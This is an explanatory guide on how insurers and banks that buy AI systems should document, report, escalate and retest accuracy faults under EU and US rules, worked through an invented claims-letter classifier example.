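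Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

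### A health insurance example

Suppose a health insurer buys a newly released pricing system in January 2028, after the duties have started to apply. In March it tests the system on 500 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one in each pair includes routine records from a maternity clinic. In 60 pairs, the system quotes about 15% more for the application with those records. It seems to treat ordinary pregnancy checks as signs of long-term illness.

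EU equality law bars insurers from charging individuals different premiums because of the costs of pregnancy and maternity. The insurer followed the provider's instructions, and its test shows that the system may overcharge women because of a pregnancy, so it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to fundamental rights. The insurer must tell its supervisor and the provider without undue delay and suspend its use of the system. It can price applications by hand or go back to an older method.

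The insurer would probably prefer to suspend the system only for applications with maternity records. Article 26(5) refers to suspending the use of "that system" and does not mention partial suspension. An authority might accept partial suspension if the insurer could reliably identify every affected application, but the insurer should ask first.

The insurer then checks its past quotes and confirms on 3 April that 130 women paid too much. The problem has now probably led to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which would make it a serious incident. The insurer must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority, even though it told both about the test result in March.

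A delay at this point could also harm the provider. Under Article 73, the 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If they run from when the insurer became aware, the deadline is 18 April, and an insurer that waited until 14 April to notify the provider would leave it four days to report. It is unclear from the wording when the deployer's awareness counts, so the provider should want to be notified on the first day.

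Article 73 forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authority. The provider should therefore report before it sends out a correction, and preserve the faulty version. The insurer still has to deal with the 130 customers, because fixing the model does not refund them. Insurance and equality law will determine what the insurer owes them.

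The letter reader is not on the Act's high-risk list. If it delayed urgent claims, the insurer would have no duty under Article 26(5) to report the delays or suspend the system, however serious the delays were. The insurer's duties would come from insurance law, from DORA where that applied, and from its promises to policyholders.

### What US banks have instead

American bank regulators' guidance on bought models contains nothing like Article 26(5). On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk of losses and bad decisions caused by faulty or misused models. The new text appears in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, and in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance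 on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2.

The guidance applies the same principles to bought models, but acknowledges that a vendor may not give a bank the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model. Good practice includes understanding the model's design and development data and having someone inside or outside the bank validate the model. The bank should also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes over time. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for validating vendor models as streamlined compared with those in the 2011 version.

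The agencies also mention using this analysis to support an overlay, an adjustment the bank makes to the model's output. Suppose a vendor's credit model predicts that 4% of self-employed borrowers will default, but 6% do. The bank could add two percentage points to the prediction for that group. This may protect the bank, but the model stays wrong for every other bank that uses it, and the right adjustment may change when the vendor next updates the model.

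The passage on vendor products does not mention telling the vendor about such an error. Elsewhere, the guidance advises banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model whose performance differs meaningfully from expectations. A bank usually cannot recalibrate or redevelop a vendor's model, so following this advice means asking the vendor to do so.

The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a conventional machine-learning model that predicts defaults, but not a letter-reading tool built on a large language model. The agencies leave each bank to determine suitable controls for excluded systems through its own risk management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with unusually complex models may need it too.

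The agencies will not criticise a bank just for ignoring the guidance, for example by skipping a recommended test. But they warn in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A bank could face action, for instance, if it kept relying on a model it knew to be badly wrong and the losses threatened its finances.

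*OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in August that the two agencies had adopted rules directing examiners to focus on material financial risks. Examiners may therefore give less attention to a weakness that inconveniences customers but costs the bank little, unless the weakness breaks a law.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on generative AI on 4 November 2026, when *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC uses "super intelligence", a name from a recent executive order, for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The term therefore covers ordinary systems as well as ones that outperform humans. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because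 the April guidance already covers the rest.

The framework has 16 components in six groups. The OCC puts third-party and vendor risk (component 2.9) in the "assurance" group, along with testing, documentation and internal audit. That group covers evidence that controls continue to work. A deployer's test results fit there because they are often the best evidence a bank can produce about a vendor's system.

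The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, more than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same logic, a finding of a 1% error rate deserves a faster response in the payment agent than in the drafting tool.

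Several other components concern what happens after a test. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Internal reports may cover incidents, exceptions to controls and compensation for customers. For systems with more serious consequences, a bank may plan and test how to suspend the system and recover. The summary notes that laws, regulations and contracts may require notifications, but the framework creates no new duty to notify the provider.

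The OCC's framework does not create any other duty for banks either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. Still, as with the IAIS paper, a bank that knows what supervisors may ask has a reason to prepare answers.

The agencies are also revising their broader third-party guidance, and their proposal resembles the IAIS's compromise. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for what their providers do when performing regulated banking activities. But if a financial technology company could not share certain information, a bank could decide that other factors made up for the missing information. Examiners would consider the bank's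 reasonable judgement about risk.

This proposal is not final, and it would not be binding even if adopted. On 13 November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the agencies had extended the public comment period by a month, to 16 December. The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties remains in place until they replace it.

### US insurers and the Colorado rule

US states regulate insurance. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. About half the states have since issued it in some form. The bulletin reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the laws against unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling. These laws bind insurers whether or not their state has issued the bulletin.

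The bulletin advises insurers that buy AI systems to examine the provider and its system, so that decisions which could harm consumers meet the same legal standards as the insurer's own. It also suggests contract terms on audits and on cooperation with regulators. In the consultation on the IAIS paper, the NAIC asked the IAIS to describe the bulletin's content on third parties as "expectations", and the IAIS agreed. The bulletin does not specifically advise insurers to report weaknesses to the provider, but an insurer would struggle to bring a faulty system up to the legal standard without doing so.

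Colorado came closest to giving a deployer's report legal force. Under the state's 2024 AI Act, a developer would have had 90 days to inform the attorney general and the other deployers it knew of after receiving a credible report from a deployer that the developer's high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination. The rule covered only discrimination, so a report about badly scanned letters would not have triggered it unless the errors unfairly affected a protected group.

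The rule appears to have been dropped. Colorado's legislature first postponed the Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on documentation and consumer notices, so a Colorado deployer can't count on its report triggering a 90-day deadline for the developer.

| Source | Status | What it means after a material finding |
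|---|---|---|
| Insurance Core Principle 8.8 | Standard for supervisors; binds insurers through national law | The insurer stays accountable and keeps equal oversight of material activities |
| IAIS paper, paragraphs 49 and 58 | Guidance | Oversee the system as if it were the insurer's own; the insurer "could" tell the provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Binding on deployers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Inform the provider; if there is a risk, also inform the authority and suspend use |
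| EU AI Act, Articles 20, 72 and 73 | Binding, mainly on providers of high-risk systems | Monitor, investigate, correct and report serious incidents |
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Guidance; excludes generative and agentic AI | Validate and monitor vendor models; consider adjusting the output |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Resource for examiners | No new duty for banks |
| NAIC model bulletin | Guidance on binding state insurance law | Ensure that decisions based on a bought system meet the insurer's legal standards |

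### What changes once the deployer knows

Many legal duties depend on what a company knew or had reason to know. The insurer with the letter reader could say that it had no reason to expect trouble with bad scans until it tested the system and recorded that they cause about 1,680 misclassifications a year. That is about 32 a week, so if the insurer does nothing for eight weeks, about 260 more letters will be misclassified because of a problem that it had already measured and judged to be material.

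This matters in an ordinary negligence claim, where courts commonly ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions. The insurer's own report would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. If it mentions that staff could have read the poor scans, it might also help show that a reasonable company would have taken precautions. The claimant would still have to prove the rest of the claim, such as that the delay caused a loss.

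Under the AI Act, a recorded finding can give a deployer the "reason to consider" that triggers the duties to inform and suspend. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. Authorities deciding on a fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, what the company did to reduce the harm, and whether it reported the breach itself. A company that recorded a serious test result but neither acted on it nor reported it would do badly on all three factors.

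A finding makes similar failures foreseeable, but not every later failure. If the insurer knows that the system misreads faint dates, it should expect that the system may also misread faint amounts. A test on blurred scans, however, gives little evidence about whether the system will misread letters in another language.

A company that chooses not to test still takes a risk, because complaints, staff reports or a warning from another customer can give it reason to know of a problem. An insurer that never tested an important system would also have to explain how it kept the oversight that Principle 8.8 requires. Companies still have an incentive not to test, since a lawyer can more easily use a damaging test report than prove that a company should have run the test. Supervisors can weaken that incentive by treating a finding followed by prompt action as evidence of good oversight.

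Continuing to use a system after a material finding can sometimes be justified. Switching off the letter reader might delay every claim, while sending poor scans to staff would deal with most of the known problem. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly suggests that a bank that must use a model before it has finished validating it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely, and tell the relevant people about its limitations. An insurer that decides to keep using a system should record who made the decision, when, why and until what date it applies. However, the insurer must suspend use of a high-risk system that presents a risk under the AI Act.

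The insurer remains responsible to claimants after reporting its findings to the provider. But once the provider has clear evidence that bad scans cause misclassified letters, it can no longer plausibly treat the next complaint as an isolated error. If the system is high-risk, the same evidence may give the provider reason to consider that the system breaches the Act, in which case Article 20 requires it to act immediately.

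## Writing the report and finding the right recipient

A provider's engineers usually have to reproduce a fault before they can fix it. An insurer that writes only "your system misreads our letters" gives them little help, because the system may exist in several versions and run with different settings for each customer. The insurer also has to reach someone who can investigate, which can be difficult because AI companies designed most of their public reporting channels for attacks and harmful content rather than ordinary losses of accuracy.

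### What the provider needs to know

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared existing forms for reporting AI flaws and asked developers what information they needed to fix a flaw. Developers wanted to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location. The access channel is how a customer reaches the model, such as through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. The location matters because local laws differ. Most forms either had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

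How often a customer encounters a fault can depend heavily on the access channel, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* illustrates. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs worsened the answers of its Claude models. One bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. At those rates, a customer testing 1,000 letters would have encountered the bug about 160 times in that hour, about twice at Amazon's peak, and almost certainly never through Google. The resulting complaints contradicted each other, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Its engineers isolated the bugs partly by using examples of bad answers, specific changes that users had noticed, and patterns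 across different uses.

The deployer should also describe its own setup exactly, including its instructions to the system, the image resolution and any optional features. When the quality of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, fell in 2026, the company's own testing missed all three causes. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. A deployer therefore shouldn't assume that the provider already knows about a loss of a few percentage points.

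Exact times help engineers find the failures in their logs. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* also lists request IDs, the labels a service attaches to individual calls, among the details to send.

The report should say what share of letters fail and how often a failing letter fails again when resubmitted. In the insurer's test, the 70 letters that went from right to wrong failed on every run, so an engineer needs only one of them to see the fault. A fault that affects any letter at random in one run out of 50 is much harder to study. In the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, a report that hostile text can hijack an AI agent qualifies only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. That rule doesn't apply to a system that reads letters, but a support engineer who tries to reproduce a fault three times and never sees it may close the case.

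The deployer also has to explain the consequences, because the provider sees a wrong label but not the family waiting for emergency accommodation. If the deployer lists the causes it has ruled out, the provider doesn't have to repeat those tests.

Finally, the report should give a date by which the deployer wants a reply. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days, and Anthropic promises the same in its bug bounty rules, so a deployer can reasonably ask its provider for an acknowledgment in that time. The date for a full answer should depend on how much harm the problem could do in the meantime. At about 32 misclassified letters a week, a two-week wait means about 65 more unless the insurer takes precautions.

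### The claims-letter report

The insurer's report might look like this. The version numbers, dates and settings are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and contact | CL-014, 23 November 2026; head of claims systems |
| System and version | Letter classifier 4.2, in use since 19 October; the insurer does not know the underlying model |
| Access channel and location | Provider's programming interface, called from the insurer's claims software in Ireland |
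| Settings | Standard instructions; document retrieval on; images at 200 dots per inch; new session for each letter |
| Expected result | The class that two claims handlers agreed on, for both the clean copy and the bad scan |
| Actual result | 940 of 1,000 clean copies right, but only 890 of the bad scans; 70 letters changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right |
| Size and repeatability | Loss of 5.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.2 to 6.8); repeated runs on the same copy give the same answer |
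| Consequences | About 1,200 extra errors a year (760 to 1,640); urgent claims wait behind routine ones |
| Checks so far | Loss of 4.6 points with retrieval off; 0.9 points on version 4.1 |
| Still unknown | Whether the model, the image processing or the instructions changed in 4.2; whether the insurer's own image compression contributes |
| How to reproduce it | Submit the 18 attached pairs that fail and the 18 that succeed, using the settings above; right answers, times and request IDs attached |
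| Interim measure | Staff are reading poor scans by hand, which the insurer can sustain until 18 December |
| Who else knows | Nobody outside the insurer; the provider may forward this report to the model's developer |
| Request | Acknowledge by 26 November. By 7 December, state whether the fault is reproducible, what changed in 4.2, whether it affects other customers, and when to expect a correction |

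The insurer doesn't blame the model or demand retraining, because the provider might then spend weeks on the model when the fault was elsewhere in the update.

The report also covers only one fault. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requests one vulnerability per report, and the practice suits ordinary faults as well. If the insurer finds that the system also mishandles letters in Polish, a separate report prevents the provider from closing both problems after fixing only one.

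### Removing customer data and holding cases back

The insurer tested real letters, which contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. Blacking these out changes the image, which may remove the fault or create a new one. A substitute letter is safer, and the insurer can make one in five steps.

1. Replace each name, address and number with an invented one of the same type and length.
2. Move every date by the same number of days, so that the intervals between the accident, the letter and the policy's start stay the same.
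3. Change any unusual facts. Neighbours may recognise a claimant whose greenhouse was hit by a hot-air balloon, even without a name.
4. Print the new letter and scan or photograph it in the same way as the original. If the original was handwritten, someone else should copy it out, because handwriting can identify a person. Remove the time and place that phones often store inside photographs.
5. Submit the clean copy and the bad scan to the system, and use the pair only if it fails in the same way as the original.

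Suppose the insurer makes substitutes for 21 letters and 18 still fail. It sends those 18 and looks at the other three, because whatever changed in them may be a clue to the cause. The insurer still reports the failure rate from the original 1,000 letters, since it chose these examples because they fail.

The provider may already have the originals in its logs, but its engineers may not be able to read them. Anthropic's privacy controls, for example, limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. A feedback button may send the whole letter for review, so the insurer should find out what the button transmits before its staff press it.

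The insurer should not send all its test cases, even with the personal data removed. If engineers adjust the system until it handles the examples they receive, it may still fail on similar letters. The insurer therefore sets aside 700 of its 1,000 pairs at random for later checks before choosing any examples. The remaining 300 pairs include 21 of the 70 letters that the system got wrong only when they were badly scanned, and the insurer makes substitutes for these 21. The other 49 are among the 700 pairs it set aside.

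The provider's system processed the reserved letters during the test, so the insurer should ask the provider not to train on them and should keep the right answers to itself.

### Which channel to use

A deployer has four main routes for reporting a finding.

| Route | What it is for | Fit for the claims-letter fault |
|---|---|---|
| Account manager or support contract | Faults in a service the customer pays for | Good; the natural first step |
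| Security reporting programme | Attacks on systems, accounts or data | Poor, unless someone could exploit the fault |
| Safety or content form | Harmful output and ways around safety measures | Poor |
| Outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Security flaws, especially ones that affect several companies | Poor, unless someone could exploit the fault |

The insurer should open a support ticket, which creates a dated record and a reference number, and send that number to the account manager. An account manager can get attention for a report but usually can't diagnose a fault.

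An ordinary loss of accuracy is unlikely to qualify under the rules of the three best-known developers' public reporting programmes, so the insurer may be unable to use this route even if its provider is also the model's developer.

OpenAI's November 2025 policy on security vulnerabilities excludes model behaviour, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Its 2026 safety bounty covers agent hijacking, leaks of proprietary information and attempts to evade account restrictions, but excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safety measures). OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have discrete remedies, but a misread date does not fit these criteria well. In a 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI explained that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed",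 and directed people to a separate form for feedback on model behaviour. That reasoning also applies to many accuracy problems.

Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 cover infrastructure and code, and exclude the content of model responses, including hallucinations. They list a separate email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form is narrower and takes techniques that consistently get around the safeguards against biological threats. A deployer with a useful accuracy test might do better to send it to the general feedback address in the 2025 postmortem, where Anthropic invited developers and researchers to share their ways of evaluating model quality.

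Google launched a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it covers attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information, but not prompt injections, jailbreaks or alignment issues as such. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that it also excludes hallucinations. Google wants people to report content problems through each product's feedback function. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that this function records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need for diagnosis. But an insurer that uses a Google model inside another company's software may never see Google's feedback button.

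An insurer that finds a plain accuracy fault can therefore report it only through customer support or general feedback, where nobody promises a reward and the published three-day targets for security reports don't apply. This makes the support contract more important for accuracy faults than for attacks.

Security programmes also struggle with the volume of reports. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported that a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed reviewers. Google paused the open-source programme for product vulnerabilities but did not pause its AI programme. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, noted that Google had already complained in March about reports of hallucinated bugs. Anthropic's rules require a working demonstration and allow it to close theoretical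 reports written by AI. A deployer that uses AI to find or describe a fault should have a person reproduce it before sending the report.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps people who find security flaws work with the affected companies. It accepts anonymous reports about any company's systems, but its form is for vulnerabilities. The insurer could use it if criminals were exploiting faint dates, several providers had the same weakness, and some of them didn't answer.

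Public databases accept a wider range of problems. The AI Vulnerability Database, for instance, has a category for performance failures. An entry there may warn other users, but the database's staff cannot fix the system.

### Sending one report to several recipients

Longpre and colleagues studied 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, who tried prototypes of a new reporting form, answered questions or discussed its design. Security researchers used the prototype form to report real flaws they had already found.

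Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields in OpenAI's security bounty to 53 in MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while the recipients wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce the flaws.

The new form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third question stops the submission and brings up guidance on contacting the proper authorities. The answers to the first two determine which questions follow. For the claims letters, the insurer would answer yes to the second question, because a fraudster could fade a date on purpose.

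The software then turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file. By default it doesn't store the report. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the software suggests the organisations concerned as recipients. The insurer should check this selection, because some databases publish what they receive.

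FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, including an ordinary loss of accuracy. But each recipient decides what it will investigate, and a developer that excludes hallucinations from its bounty may also exclude a misread date reported through FLARE-AI. Automatic routing also requires the reporter to know which model is involved, and the insurer in the example does not. The 32 organisations included developers, universities and security bodies but no insurer, bank or hospital, so the form reflects the needs of researchers better than those of deployers.

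The study does not test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster sorting or better coordination, and leaves those questions to future research. It also has no figures on how many AI flaws developers repair after receiving reports through this form or any other. It cites evidence that disclosure has sped up repairs of conventional software, but those repairs often involve correcting a few lines of code, and a model's flawed behaviour may not come from any single line.

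### Passing a finding up the chain

Suppose the provider built its letter reader on a large developer's model and buys access to that model through a cloud company. The insurer sends its report to the provider, which reproduces the fault and then sends the same images to the model, bypassing its own software. If the errors disappear, the provider's software is probably responsible. If they remain, the provider should report them to the developer, through the cloud company's support channel if the provider's contract requires it.

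The provider is the right party to pass the finding on to the developer because it has information the insurer lacks. The developer won't recognize the insurer's "version 4.2", but the provider can translate it into a model name, model version, cloud region and set of request IDs. The provider can also tell the developer whether the fault began when it switched models.

A finding can get lost at several points. A support agent may close the ticket on the grounds that AI systems sometimes make mistakes. The provider may add a workaround for the insurer and never tell the developer, which leaves the fault in place for everyone else who uses the model. Or the provider may forward a one-line summary without the examples, and then the developer cannot distinguish the finding from ordinary complaints. Even if the developer finds the cause, it will reply to the provider, and the insurer may never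 hear the answer.

The insurer can reduce these risks by asking the provider when it forwarded the report, to whom, and under what reference number. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend that organisations track and prioritise the issues their testers find. For a bought system, one named employee at the insurer should therefore keep the finding open until the recipient's answer reaches the insurer, even if the provider has already closed its ticket.

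If the provider won't forward the report, the insurer can send it directly to the developer after checking the confidentiality clause in its contract. The insurer should attach the substitute letters and name the provider's product. This is a weaker option because the developer may be unable to find the failures without the provider's request IDs. FLARE-AI doesn't yet solve the problem either, as Longpre and colleagues leave the handling of flaws that spread through AI supply chains for future work.

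### When to tell others

*Coordinated disclosure* starts with reporting a flaw privately to the provider that can fix it. While the provider confirms the flaw and works on a correction, it and the reporter agree on who else needs to know, what each of them should be told, and when. Buyers as well as researchers can use this procedure. OpenAI, for example, has a policy for reporting flaws in other companies' products, including software its own staff use, and generally follows the vendor's reporting process.

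The deployer should settle disclosure terms before it submits anything, because a reporting programme may have its own. Anthropic asks researchers in its bounty programme not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to a third party until it confirms in writing that they may. OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details confidential while it works on a fix. An insurer that wants to warn others in its industry should say so in the report and propose a date. It should also state that any legal duty to notify an authority comes first.

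The provider is usually the best party to tell its other customers, because it knows who they are and which versions they use. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic did this through a public status page. Its notices, collected under *Model output quality* (2025), named an additional affected model on 12 September and linked to the full explanation on 17 September. Developers could also warn each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued for a process for developers to disclose significant risks and remedies to one another, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

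Industry sharing centres, where companies exchange warnings about cyber threats, are most useful for reporting attacks. According to Linklaters, the FSB's proposed practices include sharing relevant information to manage AI-related cyber risks. If criminals are already hiding instructions in claims letters, other insurers need a warning at once, even if there is no fix yet. The warning can advise them to have staff check letters for hidden text, and it can leave out the wording that makes the attack work. If nobody is using the attack yet, the insurer should normally give the provider time to correct the weakness before warning others.

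An ordinary fault seldom justifies going around the provider, but the claims-letter case could become an exception. If the provider confirms on 7 December that the fault affects other insurers and then doesn't tell them, claimants will keep losing time when those insurers could protect them by having staff read poor scans. The reporting insurer should ask the provider to send the others this advice within days. If the provider refuses, the reporting insurer could send the advice through a sharing centre, as far as its contract allows, and leave out the detail about faint accident dates that a fraudster could use.

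## How the provider investigates and corrects, and how the deployer checks

Once a provider receives a deployer's report, it has to reproduce the fault, decide how serious it is and choose a remedy. The deployer usually has little say in these decisions, and a remedy that fixes the reported fault can make the system worse at something else. The deployer should therefore test the corrected system before relying on it.

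### Reproducing the fault and rating its severity

An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has received the report. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its AI models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers. They had responded to 3,635 (71%), but Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 (12%).

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) that when an audit finds problems, the provider name someone responsible for each finding, set priorities by risk, test again after the fix, keep the results from before and after, and report progress regularly. These recommendations concern audits, but a deployer that reports a finding itself can still ask who is responsible for it and request both sets of results.

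In the claims-letter example, the provider acknowledges the report on 25 November. An engineer submits the 36 attached pairs with the insurer's settings and gets the same 18 failures and 18 successes. The engineer then replaces parts of version 4.2 with their predecessors, one at a time, which the insurer could not do. The errors remain with the old image processing, but nearly all of them disappear with the old model. The fault therefore lies in the model that the provider introduced with 4.2.

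Some faults are much harder to diagnose. One of the bugs behind the 2025 drop in Claude's quality came and went depending on unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on its Sonnet 4 model but undid the suspect change there as a precaution. When a provider cannot reproduce a fault, the deployer can still ask it to undo the suspect change if that is easy to do.

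A provider may also reply that its own tests show no problem. Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The insurer should ask whether the provider's tests include any bad scans.

Even when both sides agree that a fault exists, they may disagree about its severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and the maintainers' severity ratings for flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, but they also have to do the repairs, which gives them a reason to prefer a low rating.

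The insurer could easily have the same argument with its provider. Accuracy falls by 5.0 points on the 24,000 badly scanned letters among the 200,000 it receives each year, which lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. A provider whose other customers mostly receive typed emails might call that minor. The provider will use its own rating to place the fault in its queue, but the finding remains material to the insurer.

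### Choosing a remedy

The provider has five main options. The speeds in the table are rough guides.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Hours or days, if the provider kept it | Everyone using the faulty version | Old faults return and newer improvements disappear |
| Changed instructions or filters | Days | Inputs that the new rule covers | The rule may catch good inputs; the model keeps its weakness |
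| Retraining | Weeks or months | Similar inputs, including some that nobody reported | Accuracy may fall on other inputs |
| Documented limitation | Days | Customers who read it and change how they work | Deployers bear the work and the cost |
| Refusal to act | Immediate | Nobody | The fault remains |

Returning to an earlier version is often the best first step because it gives the provider time to make a lasting repair. Anthropic did this with another of its 2025 bugs, in which a change on 25 August made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The company reversed the change on 2 September.

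Filters and similar workarounds are also quick, but they can hide a deeper fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes excluded the most probable next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a different bug, which began to produce bad answers. A deployer should therefore retest when a provider removes a workaround as well as when it adds one.

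Retraining can remove more of the weakness, but its effects are less predictable. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model uses many of the same parameters to read clean letters and bad scans, so training it on faint letters may also change how it reads clear ones.

A documented limitation can affect a large share of cases. Epic Systems sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It advises them to disregard the current model's scores during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed this advice when they tested the model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and had to exclude 30.1% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A hospital that accepts the limitation needs another way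 to detect sepsis in such patients.

A provider can reasonably refuse to act on a finding. Anthropic's dashboard mentions "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to repair, for instance because they affect code that users rarely reach. An AI provider might likewise refuse to retrain a model to suit one customer's unusual scanner. A quick refusal with reasons is more useful to the deployer than months of silence, because the deployer can start looking for its own solution.

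The letter classifier's provider chooses to train the model further on artificially blurred and crooked letters. On 14 December, it gives the insurer access to version 4.3 for testing.

### Releasing the correction

A correction may reach different customers at different times. Anthropic began releasing its fix for misdirected requests on 4 September 2025. The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's by 16 September, but was still on its way to Amazon's when Anthropic published its account on 17 September. A customer on Amazon's service who retested on 10 September could have concluded that the fix didn't work. The deployer should ask when the correction will reach the platform it uses, and confirm the version before testing.

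If customers have to install or switch to the new version themselves, many will not do so for years. Epic released its revised sepsis model in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations still used the original and 95 used the revised one, according to Wong and colleagues.

The provider should therefore tell other customers which versions and inputs are affected, how to get the correction, and what to do until they have it. It should also tell them about any known side effects, so that each customer can decide whether the new version suits its own work.

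### Retesting the letter classifier

The insurer first checks the fault it reported. It takes the 700 pairs it withheld from the provider, prepares another 300, and submits all 1,000 to version 4.3. The system correctly classifies 925 clean copies and 917 bad scans, so the scan-related loss has fallen from 5.0 points to 0.8.

The system gets 20 letters right only when they are clean and 12 only when they are badly scanned, so the 95% interval for the accuracy lost to bad scanning is about −0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. Even at the top of that range, bad scanning would cause about 460 extra errors a year, fewer than the 500 the insurer had decided would be material. If the insurer stopped here, it would accept the correction.

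But the loss can also shrink because accuracy on clean letters falls. Accuracy on bad scans rose by 2.7 points, from 89.0% to 91.7%. The other 1.5 points of the apparent improvement came from a drop in accuracy on clean letters, from 94.0% in the first test to 92.5% now.

This drop could still be due to chance. In a test of 1,000 clean letters, the margin of error on such a change would be about 1.6 points, slightly more than the drop. So the insurer runs both versions on 10,000 past clean letters whose correct class it knows. The old version, 4.2, scores 94.0%, and the new version, 4.3, scores 92.5%. Version 4.3 gets 400 letters wrong that 4.2 got right, and 250 right that 4.2 got wrong. The margin of error is now 0.5 points, so version 4.3 is almost certainly worse on clean letters.

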